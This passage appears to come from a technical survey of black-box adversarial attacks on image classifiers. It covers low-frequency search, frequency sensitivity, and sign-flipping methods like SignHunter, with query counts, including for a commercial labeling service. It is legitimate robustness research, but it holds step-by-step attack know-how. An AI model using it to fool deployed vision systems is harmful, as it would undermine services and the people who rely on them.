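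If a low-frequency subspace contains a quarter of the gradient's squared length, three-quarters lies outside it. Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether a few large components make up most of the gradient, as compressed sensing (a way to recover sparse signals from few measurements) would require. They found no significant sparsity in pixels, wavelets or principal components. A low-frequency attack can therefore omit most of the gradient only because its steps need little alignment with the full gradient.

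### Query savings

Several attacks already draw random directions, so restricting the search to low frequencies takes only a small change. The table gives median query counts on ResNet-50 for three of these attacks.

| Attack | Original | Low-frequency version | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, untargeted | 4,020 | 1,128 | 3.6-fold |
| NES, targeted | 22,389 | 12,444 | 1.8-fold |
| SimBA, untargeted | 944 | 582 | 1.6-fold |
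| SimBA, targeted | 7,038 | 4,854 | 1.4-fold |

The boundary attack uses only labels. It starts from a misclassified noise image. At each step it adds random noise, moves the image closer to the original, and keeps the change if the image is still misclassified. Guo, Frank and Weinberger drew the noise from low frequencies and chose the cutoff for each image separately, by running several cutoffs in parallel and repeatedly stopping the less successful half. They also fixed one of the step sizes, so each iteration needed one query instead of two. This accounts for a factor of about two in the query reduction, which leaves a factor of roughly 1.8 for the low frequencies.

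Their version of NES kept half of the frequencies per axis, or a quarter of the dimensions. On a linear margin, this could reduce queries at most fourfold, even if the subspace contained the whole gradient. The measured reduction was 1.8-fold, which implies that the subspace contained about 45% of the gradient. The success rate also rose from 94.7% to 98.6%, with perturbations of nearly the same length.

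SimBA-DCT, the cosine variant of SimBA, adds or subtracts one cosine pattern at a time. Guo and colleagues started with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and added another thirty-second whenever the attack had tried all the available patterns. On a ResNet-50, 98% of the cosine directions lowered the true-class probability when either added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the pixel directions. The average length of the untargeted perturbations was 3.06 with cosine patterns and 3.98 with pixels.

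The saving in queries is smaller partly because SimBA uses a fixed step size. The number of steps it needs on a linear margin grows with √d, so replacing d with a value of m/s four times smaller only halves the steps. Under this scaling, the 1.6-fold saving corresponds to a 2.6-fold reduction in effective dimension (m/s).

Restricting the search to low frequencies doesn't work for every image. Targeted SimBA-DCT succeeded on 96.5% of images, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. SimBA-DCT also used more queries on average (8,824 against 7,899), although its median was lower. For a few images, the low frequencies apparently contain too little of the gradient.

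The published untargeted average of 1,283 queries may also be hard to match on other networks. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports a new run of SimBA-DCT on ImageNet with 2,112 queries and a success rate of 86.9%, compared with the 97.8% published earlier. The new run appears to use Inception-v3, which Guo and colleagues had found much harder to attack than ResNet-50, so the two results may be consistent.

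### Cosines, resizing and learned components

The previous section left open whether subspaces learned from other networks' gradients offer more than smoothness. Li and colleagues made a suitable comparison with QEBA, a version of the label-only attack HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a subspace. They tried three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions each:

- perturbations enlarged from a 56 × 56 grid by bilinear resizing
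- the lowest quarter of the cosine frequencies per axis
- the top principal components of 280,000 gradients, averaged over five other ImageNet networks

The table shows how often each attack on a ResNet-18 brought the mean squared error below 0.001, which corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 12.

| Queries | HopSkipJump | Resizing | Cosines | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
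| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

All three subspaces saved roughly half the queries or a little less. They differed by at most three of the 50 test image pairs, too few to rank them. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 gradients were not enough to find the best components in 150,528 dimensions, but an attacker who computed all those gradients did no better than one who enlarged a small grid of random numbers. This supports the explanation that learned subspaces help mainly because they are smooth.

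### Frequency sets of equal size

Restricting an attack to low frequencies reduces the number of dimensions it searches and changes the kind of pattern it adds to the image. If the classifier's margin is linear in the input, searching fewer dimensions can't by itself reduce the number of queries, because a random subspace with a tenth of the dimensions captures, on average, only a tenth of the gradient's squared norm.

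Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this on real networks by comparing four sets with equal numbers of frequencies. They used a white-box attack that follows the gradient with momentum, and masked the cosine coefficients of the perturbation throughout. For 299 × 299 images, a typical set kept 18.3% of the frequencies:

- The low set kept the 128 lowest frequencies per axis.
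- The high set removed a square block of the lowest frequencies and kept what remained, which works out as everything above about the 270th frequency on at least one axis.
- The middle set removed equal numbers of coefficients from the low and high ends, leaving a band between roughly the 191st and 230th frequencies.
- The random set kept about 29 randomly chosen rows and columns of coefficients. Its results are averages over three draws.

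Sharma and colleagues ran the attacks on 1,000 images with ℓ∞ budgets of 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones. In the white-box tests, they attacked the same network they had used to compute the gradient. In the grey-box tests, they computed the perturbation on an adversarially trained network and then put one of four image-cleaning steps in front of that network. In the transfer tests, they computed the perturbation on other networks and sent it to the target without any search.

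The low set beat the high, middle and random sets in all three settings. Smoothing or resizing the perturbation gave the same pattern as the low set. The number of dimensions therefore can't explain the result. The middle set lies well above the middle of the spectrum at this size, so the test doesn't show how quickly the advantage fades just above the low set.

Compared with an unrestricted attack, the low set helped only when defenses were involved:

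| Setting | Low set compared with no restriction |
|---|---|
| White-box, undefended network | Worse |
| White-box, adversarially trained network | Better with one untargeted step or ten targeted steps, but not with ten untargeted steps |
| Grey-box | Much better |
| Transfer to defended networks | Much better untargeted, no success targeted |
| Transfer between undefended networks | No better |

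Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the defenses, which protected mainly against high-frequency perturbations. The low-frequency attack was about as effective against the adversarially trained network as against the undefended one, while the unrestricted attack was much weaker against the adversarially trained network. The best image-cleaning step from a 2017 competition gave no added protection against low-frequency perturbations.

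The lack of a gain on undefended networks is consistent with the query savings on undefended ResNets. A white-box attacker already has the full gradient, so masking part of it can only remove useful directions. A black-box attacker has to query the model to learn about the gradient, so it benefits when each query captures more of it. The equal-size comparison is relevant to query savings because it indicates that low frequencies contain more useful directions than other sets of the same size, but Sharma and colleagues didn't count queries.

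Restricting a black-box attack to low frequencies can help much more when a defense blurs or simplifies the image. Guo, Frank and Weinberger compressed images with JPEG or reduced each color value to 3 bits before passing them to a ResNet-50. The ordinary boundary attack then made no progress in 30,000 queries, while the low-frequency version reduced the average mean squared error to about 0.001.

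### CIFAR-10

The advantage largely disappears on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10. Targeted SimBA-DCT needed 353 queries on average, compared with 322 for the pixel version, and its perturbations were slightly larger. Tu and colleagues' AutoZOOM also did worse with resizing than without it.

Sharma and colleagues found that every restriction to low frequencies made a white-box attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network less successful. The attack's success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 frequencies per axis to 46.4% with 16 and 26.5% with 4. The success rate of attacks transferred from another adversarially trained network fell from 38.1% to 20.0%. They conclude that images this small lack the wide range of frequencies found in large photographs.

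A 32 × 32 image has few frequencies that an attack can do without, since even its finest patterns may carry the outline of an object. A white-box attack restricted to 16 frequencies per axis kept 85% of its original success rate with a quarter of the dimensions, so the drop in success doesn't by itself rule out a query saving. Garcia and colleagues found that resizing saved queries for label-only attacks on robust CIFAR-10 networks. The evidence against a saving is therefore strongest for undefended networks, where SimBA-DCT and AutoZOOM both did worse.

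### Visibility at equal norm

A low-frequency perturbation may be easier to see than pixel noise of the same norm, which would make it unfair to compare the two attacks' query counts at equal norm. Sharma and colleagues found that perturbations restricted to the lowest 128 frequencies or fewer were visible at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, while unrestricted ones were not. The images still looked like the same objects. Guo, Frank and Weinberger describe all their perturbations as imperceptible.

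The difference in perturbation size probably explains most of this disagreement. A change of 16/255 in every value of a 299 × 299 color image has an ℓ2 length of 32, while the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were typically between 2 and 5. Both judgments also rest on example images rather than tests with viewers. Pixel-based attacks also have visible flaws, and *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) criticizes their unnatural high-frequency artifacts.

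The objection could matter a great deal for query counts because the number of probes grows with 1/ε². If the attacker must halve the perturbation budget ε to keep the change equally hard to see, a fourfold saving disappears. Some low-frequency attacks match or improve on the original attack's norm without a smaller budget. SimBA-DCT's perturbations were about a quarter shorter than SimBA's, and the low-frequency version of NES produced perturbations as long as the original's. But a shorter perturbation isn't necessarily less visible, so comparing norms can't settle the question.

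### Low frequencies in recent attacks

Low-frequency sampling is now a standard component of larger attacks. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a score-based attack that replaces a classifier's top K predictions, where K = 1 is the usual task. The attack estimates a gradient from low-frequency probes, follows it to the decision boundary, and then searches along semicircles for boundary points closer to the original image. By default, it keeps a quarter of the frequencies per axis.

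Reza and colleagues tested this choice with targeted attacks on the top two predictions of a ResNet-50, using 100 images. They counted an attack as successful if its perturbation had an ℓ2 length below 20.

| Frequencies kept per axis | Median length, 4,000 queries | Median length, 8,000 queries | Success, 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.82 | 10.30 | 47% |
| 1/2 | 12.55 | 8.47 | 59% |
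| 1/3 | 11.74 | 7.05 | 64% |
| 1/4 | 9.29 | 5.72 | 72% |
| 1/6 | 11.72 | 6.40 | 66% |
| 1/8 | 10.22 | 6.92 | 68% |

When the attack used only the lowest quarter of the frequencies on each axis, 4,000 queries gave shorter perturbations than 8,000 queries in the full space, so it needed less than half as many queries for the same result. If the margin is linear, the perturbation lengths imply that it needed about a third as many. Using even fewer frequencies didn't help, presumably because the share of the gradient inside the subspace then fell faster than the number of dimensions, though 100 images are too few to locate the best cutoff precisely.

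GSBA^K's performance depends on more than its use of low frequencies. At an ℓ2 budget of 4 and 1,000 queries, it fooled a ResNet-50 on 74.9% of images in untargeted attacks, about the same as the Square attack's 75.2%. In targeted attacks at the same ℓ2 budget, it succeeded on 71.6% of images after 10,000 queries, compared with 35.5% for the Square attack. The two attacks also differ in how they search, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

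A fixed cutoff does not account for differences between images. The boundary attack of Guo, Frank and Weinberger addressed this by using queries to try several cutoffs. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) instead measures how strongly each frequency band varies in the clean image and draws a starting direction with the same variances, which requires no queries or training. The attack then confines perturbations to the low-frequency part of a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version and finer details.

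## Which spatial frequencies image classifiers are sensitive to

Attacks that search only low frequencies need fewer queries on ImageNet, which suggests that classifiers are especially sensitive to slowly varying patterns. Other studies find that standard networks are more vulnerable at high frequencies, and *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) calls the two sets of findings contradictory. Much of the contradiction arises because some researchers measure sensitivity by adding up the gradient's energy (its squared length) over a whole frequency band, while others compare single frequencies or bands of equal size.

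### Spectral bias and spatial frequency

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts. "Slowly varying" refers to how the function's output changes as the input moves through the space of all possible images, whereas spatial frequency describes how pixel values vary across a single image.

The 2 × 2 image from the previous section shows that a score can be a smooth function of the input without having a low-frequency gradient, and vice versa. If a classifier's score is V(1, 1), the checkerboard coefficient, it is linear in the pixel values and therefore very smooth, but its gradient is the checkerboard, the highest spatial frequency available. If the score is instead sin(100·V(0, 0)), it oscillates rapidly as the image gets brighter, but its gradient is always a multiple of the uniform pattern, the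 lowest spatial frequency.

A network with a strong spectral bias can therefore be sensitive to any spatial frequency. This sensitivity determines which directions are worth probing, and the spectral bias affects how far the image can move before a measured slope stops being useful.

### Error maps and gradient spectra

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) randomly added a wave pattern to or subtracted it from each test image, then recorded the network's error rate. The pattern had a single spatial frequency and a fixed ℓ2 length. Repeating the test for many frequencies gives a map of the network's sensitivity.

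When waves of length 4 were added to CIFAR-10 images, a naturally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained on noisy images and an adversarially trained one were much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. When the images instead contained noise filtered to a narrow low-frequency band, the naturally trained network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

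The ImageNet map for a naturally trained ResNet-50 looks similar, but it shows only the 63 × 63 lowest frequencies, up to 31 cycles across the image. Attacks commonly use the lowest quarter of the cosine frequencies per axis, which reaches about 28 cycles. Nearly everything on the map therefore counts as low-frequency for an attacker, including most of the region where the network was sensitive. The waves added to the images were also very large, with a norm of 15.7, more than 170 times the median boundary distance of 0.09 given earlier for a ResNet-50. The map therefore may not reflect the slopes at the original images.

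Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured the slopes directly. The Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves lengths and angles, so transforming the input gradient gives the gradient with respect to the image's frequency components. They averaged the gradient over the color channels, transformed it, and added up the squared coefficients in rings. Ring k contains the patterns with about k cycles across the image, in any orientation. The sensitivity at k is

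P_k = (energy in ring k) / (energy in all rings)

where the constant pattern is left out. Averaged over 1,000 images, standard ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies, and networks for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, to low ones.

White-box attacks follow the gradient, so their perturbations have similar spectra. For the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, Yin and colleagues found that perturbations from projected gradient descent were spread evenly over all frequencies. They call these perturbations high-frequency only relative to natural images, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies.

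### Energy per band and energy per dimension

Ring k contains roughly 2πk frequencies, so outer rings cover many more dimensions than inner ones. If a gradient had the same energy at every frequency, as white noise does on average, the total energy in ring k, P_k, would grow in proportion to k and peak at the largest complete ring. A high-frequency peak in P_k therefore doesn't show that the classifier is more sensitive to any single high-frequency direction than to a low-frequency one.

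The query savings discussed earlier depend instead on energy per dimension. The table compares four idealized spectra for images 224 pixels wide, which have 112 complete rings. The inner 28 contain about a sixteenth of the frequencies in all 112.

| Spectrum | Energy per frequency | Share in inner 28 rings | Predicted saving if the gradient had this spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Constant | 6% | None |
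| Ring totals rise steadily to ring 56, then fall | Constant to ring 56, then falling | 13% | 2-fold |
| Equal ring totals | Proportional to 1/k | 25% | 4-fold |
| Typical photographs | Proportional to 1/k² | 74% | 12-fold |

Krishnamachari and colleagues describe a broad profile for ImageNet with a peak at middle frequencies, which resembles the two middle rows. The predicted savings for those rows are two to four times, close to the measured range of 1.5 to four. The third row also matches the direct measurement by Li and colleagues, who found a quarter of the gradient's energy in a sixteenth of the dimensions.

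The two findings are compatible. Most of the gradient's energy is outside the low frequencies, but the average low-frequency direction carries more of it than the average high-frequency direction.

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) took small, equal-sized blocks of cosine frequencies, from the lowest to the highest, and used DeepFool to find the shortest perturbation within each block that changed the label. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the decision boundary was much closer in the low-frequency blocks than in the high-frequency ones. If the margin is linear, the low-frequency blocks therefore contain a larger share of the gradient. They say their analysis explains why low-frequency attacks need fewer queries.

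The error maps and the boundary distances seem to conflict at the very lowest frequencies, where Yin and colleagues found the ImageNet network robust. They added one wave with a random sign, while DeepFool optimized the combination of patterns in a block. A network may be robust to most large, smooth changes in brightness and still have a nearby boundary in one low-frequency direction.

Preprocessing can increase the low-frequency advantage. If a filter in front of the network reduces a wave to a tenth of its amplitude, the gradient along that wave also falls to a tenth, by the chain rule. Blurring therefore shifts the whole system's sensitivity toward low frequencies. This can explain why low-frequency attacks did so much better against blurred or compressed images, but it doesn't explain the ordinary query savings, which also occur without a filter. Yin and colleagues note that we shouldn't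 expect removing high frequencies to make a network robust, because an attacker can find errors at the remaining frequencies.

### Differences between datasets and architectures

On CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found roughly the same boundary distance in low- and high-frequency blocks. If the energy per dimension is nearly constant, restricting the search to low frequencies can't save queries, which is consistent with the poor results of SimBA-DCT and AutoZOOM's resizing on this dataset. Nearly constant energy per dimension would also produce the high-frequency peak in the ring totals.

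Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found a stronger bias toward high frequencies on CIFAR-10. They confined white-box attacks to one of 64 frequencies at a time, and attacks at higher frequencies were more successful against a normally trained ResNet-18. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues may have found an even profile because they used a different network, DenseNet-121, or a different norm. Maiya and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget, and taking the sign of the gradient to meet it moves some low-frequency energy into high frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, they found that the gradients had more energy at low and middle frequencies.

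Results from Maiya and colleagues suggest that the difference between the datasets depends on their content as well as on the number of pixels. Sharma and colleagues had proposed image size as an explanation for their own CIFAR-10 results. Maiya and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks on ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures reduced to smaller sizes. They report that the datasets kept their different profiles, both in this test and when VGG-16 replaced ResNet-18.

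Architecture has a smaller but visible effect. Krishnamachari and colleagues found similar profiles for most popular convolutional networks on ImageNet, but Inception-v3 was more sensitive to low frequencies. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to each other, was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. Other things equal, a low-frequency search should save more queries against Inception-v3 than against that transformer. However, these profiles show the total energy in each frequency ring, so the transformer may still have above-average energy per dimension at low frequencies.

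### Natural images, convolution and training

The power of natural photographs falls off roughly as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency. Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, show how such a spectrum can shape a network. Their theory covers a network with one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer and no nonlinear activations. Training works roughly as follows:

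1. A convolution multiplies each frequency component of the image by one number, the kernel's strength at that frequency.
2. The fully connected layer multiplies the result by weights of its own, so the effect of a frequency on the output is a product of strengths in the two layers.
3. Gradient descent increases each strength at a rate proportional to the other one, to the remaining error, and to the strength of that frequency in the differences between the class averages.
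4. Starting from small random values, the dominant frequencies grow fastest and remove the error before the weaker ones have grown much.

The trained network then uses only the dominant frequencies, and because it is linear, its input gradient contains only those frequencies too. A fully connected network is not biased toward particular frequencies in this way. The theory assumes that the images of a class differ little from their average, which is far from true of photographs.

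A 1/f² spectrum can also make networks that use fine detail more sensitive to high frequencies, because photographs contain so little energy there. If a useful pattern is ten times weaker at high frequencies than at low ones, a network needs ten times the weight to get the same change in its score, so its high-frequency gradients can be large. CIFAR-10 images also have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the power spectrum alone can't explain why CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks differ.

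The information that each frequency provides about the class is a better predictor of a classifier's sensitivity to it. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images after randomly removing 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether the training data causes networks to be more sensitive to some frequencies than others. They swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet, the directions in which the decision boundary is close mostly moved to the high frequencies, though the new sensitivity profile was not an exact mirror image of the old one. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. It became insensitive to high frequencies, yet its accuracy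 on the original images was only about 3% lower. A normally trained network classified just 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, so it had relied on fine detail that was mostly unnecessary for accurate classification.

Convolution makes classifiers sensitive to wave patterns but doesn't determine which frequencies affect them most. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) analyzes linear convolutional networks whose filters wrap around at the image edges. Such a filter changes the strength and phase of a wave but not its frequency, so a single wave can always disturb the output at least as much as any other input pattern of the same size. Layers that skip positions, and average pooling, mix a few frequencies. The learned filters determine which wave disturbs the output most, and some of the measured sensitivity maps peak at middle frequencies.

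Tsuzuku and Sato also used this finding to build an attack that searches over only two whole numbers, which set the frequency of a single wave. They chose the frequency using only the network's output labels, then added the same wave to every image as a universal perturbation. Waves with an ℓ∞ size of 10/255 changed the predictions for about 40% of inputs across several architectures, and waves of 20/255 did so for about 70%.

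The training method can override the effects of data and architecture on which frequencies a classifier is sensitive to. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 25 ImageNet classes with a penalty on the gradient's energy in chosen frequency bands. A network pushed toward low frequencies reached 84.4% accuracy and one pushed toward high frequencies reached 87.3%, compared with 84.6% for standard training. Training a network toward high frequencies could therefore remove the advantage attackers gain by searching low frequencies, without reducing accuracy on clean images.

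Adversarial training also makes classifiers relatively more sensitive to low frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that it moved the decision boundary furthest away at high frequencies, even though the perturbations used in training on CIFAR-10 had hardly any energy there. Maiya and colleagues object to calling this a general shift from high to low frequencies, because ImageNet networks are already biased toward low frequencies before adversarial training. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that the spectrum of perturbations depends on both the dataset and the network's frequency bias.

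### A label-only attack based on spectral sensitivity

An attacker usually needs many queries to measure a network's frequency profile. DPAttack, the attack in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses the statistics of the clean image instead. The paper is a later version of *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*.

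One experiment tested whether image statistics predict a classifier's sensitivity to each frequency. It split images into 8 × 8 blocks, separated brightness from color, and applied the cosine transform to each block. It then added random noise to the same coefficient in every block and measured the change in the classification loss. On 1,000 ImageNet images, sensitivity fell unevenly from low to high frequencies. The table shows how sensitivity correlates with how strongly each frequency varies in clean images.

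| Channel | ViT-B-32 (vision transformer) | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Blue color difference | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.17 |
| Red color difference | 0.88 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

The paper describes the correlation as strong for both standard networks, but for ResNet-50 it is essentially zero in the brightness channel. All three networks are most sensitive to this channel, so image statistics are a poor guide to ResNet-50's most important frequencies.

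The attack starts from random noise that has the same variance as the clean image at each frequency, and keeps only the sign of each pixel's change. It then improves this pattern of signs by flipping the signs of connected groups of pixels, using only the labels the network returns.

A theorem in the paper states that the starting direction has a positive expected alignment with the signs of the true gradient. The theorem assumes that the noise is positively correlated with a random stand-in for the gradient, and that the stand-in differs from the true gradient by too little to cancel this correlation. Matching the variances can't produce such a correlation, because the attacker draws the noise without information about the gradient's signs, and every noise pattern is as likely as its negative. The noise's average alignment with any fixed gradient is therefore zero, as it is for ordinary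 random noise.

Shaping the noise can still help by making strong alignments more common, whichever their sign. Suppose that band q has m_q dimensions and contains a share s_q of the gradient's energy, and that the noise has variance v_q in each of those dimensions. Before the attacker takes signs, the mean squared cosine is approximately

Σ v_q s_q / Σ v_q m_q

This is 1/d if the variances are equal, and larger if the noise is strongest in bands with high energy per dimension. A direction with the wrong sign may also succeed, because an untargeted attack can reach any of the other 999 ImageNet classes.

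On ResNet-50, the shaped direction reached the boundary at a median ℓ2 distance of 26.1, compared with 46.7 for Gaussian noise. If the margin is linear, this corresponds to about a threefold increase in squared alignment, similar to the savings from other low-frequency searches. A pattern of alternating positive and negative segments, which ignores the image's frequencies, reached the boundary at 27.2, so most of the improvement seems to come from giving neighboring pixels the same sign. Noise shaped to a network's own sensitivity peaks helped only slightly on that network and did much worse on others.

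With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the full attack fooled ResNet-50 on 55.0% of 200 images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA, an earlier label-only attack that also flips groups of signs. The gap narrowed with more queries: the success rates were 97.5% and 93.5% at 1,000 queries, and both reached 100% at 5,000. On Google's commercial image-labeling service, with the same budget, the full attack succeeded 100% of the time and needed a median of 21 queries, while ADBA succeeded 53% of the time.

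These gains depend on the search method as well as the starting direction. In a test on a vision transformer with a cap of 500 queries, attacks using ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images with either the shaped start or a start with every sign positive. The new search, which follows the connected groups of signs in the starting pattern, raised the success rate to 85.5% with the shaped start but left it at 75.5% with the all-positive start.

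## Estimating the signs of the gradient instead of its full value

Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker needs to know only whether each derivative is positive or negative, not how large it is. Signs should take fewer queries to find than full derivatives, because a sign is a single bit and a derivative is a real number. Some of the most query-efficient attacks known do use only signs, but they succeed long before they could have found most of the signs.

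Suppose the loss is linear near the image, with gradient g. A perturbation v then raises it by g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + g_d v_d. The ℓ∞ budget limits each v_i separately to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can choose each one without regard to the others. The best choice is ε where g_i is positive and −ε where it is negative, which raises the loss by

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

The allowed perturbations form a d-dimensional box, and the best is at one of its 2^d corners. A wrong sign at position i reduces the gain by 2ε|g_i|, so each sign matters more when |g_i| is larger.

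Real losses are not linear, so Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, examined the perturbations that white-box projected gradient descent converges to. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, most pixel changes were at +ε or −ε, and ImageNet gave similar results. This may be partly because the attack moves every pixel by a fixed step and clips the result to the allowed range.

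The label-only attack *Sign-OPT* (2020) uses a single query to find the sign of the slope along one chosen direction, not the signs of the gradient's individual components.

### SignHunter on eight signs

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, introduced SignHunter, which searches for the sign vector by flipping blocks of signs:

1. Start with any vector of d signs, such as all positive, and query the model at the corner of the box that it describes.
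2. Flip all the signs and query again. Keep the flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far, and undo it otherwise.
3. Do the same with the first half of the signs, and then with the second half.
4. Continue with quarters, eighths and so on, down to single signs.
5. Stop as soon as the classifier errs. If the search ends without success, repeat it from the perturbed image.

The table shows a search for the signs of the gradient (3, 1, −1, −2, −2, −4, 1, −2), starting from eight positive signs. The gain is the change in a linear loss, in units of ε, and its maximum is 16.

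| Query | Signs flipped | Vector tested | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | + + + + + + + + | −6 | Start |
| 2 | All | − − − − − − − − | 6 | Keep |
| 3 | First half | + + + + − − − − | 8 | Keep |
| 4 | Second half | + + + + + + + + | −6 | Undo |
| 5 | First quarter | − − + + − − − − | 0 | Undo |
| 6 | Second quarter | + + − − − − − − | 14 | Keep |
| 7 | Third quarter | + + − − + + − − | 2 | Undo |
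| 8 | Fourth quarter | + + − − − − + + | 12 | Undo |
| 9–16 | One at a time | + + − − − − + − | 16 | Keep only the seventh flip |

After six queries, the attack has seven of the eight signs right and seven-eighths of the possible gain. The other ten queries correct the remaining sign. A complete search takes about 2d queries, whereas flipping the signs one at a time would take only d + 1. SignHunter is therefore slower at finding the whole vector, but it can make large gains early.

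The size of the early gains depends on the gradient. If a block contains b derivatives whose signs have no relation to the starting pattern, most of their contributions cancel, and their sum is about √b times a typical derivative instead of b times. Choosing the better sign for every block therefore gives about 1/√b of the maximum gain, which is √(k/d) for k = d/b blocks. Since k random probes give the same share, flipping blocks has no advantage over random probing on a gradient without structure.

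SignHunter may benefit from the tendency of neighboring pixels to have similar derivatives, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly say that it uses no prior knowledge about images. It starts with all signs positive and flips them in contiguous blocks, which produces smooth patterns. If the image array lists the pixels row by row, the blocks are horizontal stripes of uniform brightness, and 256 blocks divide a 299 × 299 image into stripes little more than one pixel high.

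### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked standard networks on 1,000 images per dataset with a cap of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate, followed by the mean number of queries for successful attacks.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | SignHunter | NES | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0%, 11 | 63%, 235 | 68%, 328 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12/255 | 7%, 121 | 37%, 313 | 95%, 432 |
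| ImageNet (Inception-v3) | 0.05 | 2%, 579 | 26%, 1,536 | 7%, 1,010 |

The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable. On CIFAR-10, the Bandits attack failed on 95% of images, far more often than NES, which suggests it was poorly tuned. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly had tuned the competing attacks on an artificial concave loss instead of on the networks being attacked.

On MNIST, SignHunter's 11 queries are too few to find the gradient's sign at all 784 pixels. The attack keeps only one yes-or-no result from each query, so 11 queries can distinguish at most 2,048 of the 2^784 possible sign vectors. By then it has only started testing eighths of the image. A perturbation made of a few large blocks, each lighter or darker by 0.3, is enough to fool the network.

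SignHunter needed more queries on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network but still did well. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a cap of 5,000 queries, it reduced accuracy to 47.16%, averaging 569 queries per successful attack. White-box projected gradient descent with 200 gradient computations reduced accuracy to 45.71%.

### The cost of finding every sign

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly motivate sign estimation with a result about a different kind of query. Imagine an oracle that compares a proposed sign vector with the true one and returns the number of wrong signs, known as the Hamming distance. Vaishampayan (2012), in *Query Matrices for Retrieving Binary Vectors Based on the Hamming Distance Oracle*, proves in a few lines how many queries exact recovery takes at least. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to d, so m queries can produce at most (d + 1)^m different sequences of answers.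 Every one of the 2^d possible sign vectors needs its own sequence, and therefore

m ≥ d / log₂(d + 1)

For d = 268,203, this is about 14,900 queries, one-eighteenth of the number needed to estimate the full gradient. The same counting argument holds when later queries depend on earlier answers.

This query complexity is a lower bound, so it only rules out methods that need fewer queries, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly write that the Hamming oracle "guarantees" it. Vaishampayan also cites a proof that some query sets come within a constant factor of the bound. For large d the factor is about 3.2, which would mean roughly 47,000 queries at this size.

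On a linear loss, a query at a corner of the box returns the total magnitude of the derivatives whose signs the attacker guessed correctly, minus the total magnitude of the rest. The attacker can work out the number of wrong signs from this only if all the magnitudes are equal and known, so a black-box attacker doesn't have a Hamming oracle.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried to convert directional derivatives into Hamming distances by measuring a sample of the gradient's magnitudes and using their averages. In a test with 80 signs and equal magnitudes, a search designed for the Hamming oracle found every sign after 22 queries. When the magnitudes could take two values, the search used 51 queries and got four signs wrong.

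Finding all the signs of an arbitrary d-dimensional gradient with certainty takes d measured slopes, the same number needed to find the full gradient. If an attacker has measured fewer than d slopes, some nonzero vector w is perpendicular to every direction probed. The gradients g and g + tw then give identical measurements for every number t. Wherever w has a nonzero component, a large positive or negative t can make the same component of g + tw either positive or negative, so the measurements can't determine its sign.

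If the magnitudes of the gradient's components were known to be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination of signs would give a different sum, and a single precise query could reveal all the signs. The figure of 14,900 is therefore not a lower bound for loss queries in general, nor an estimate of how many are needed in practice.

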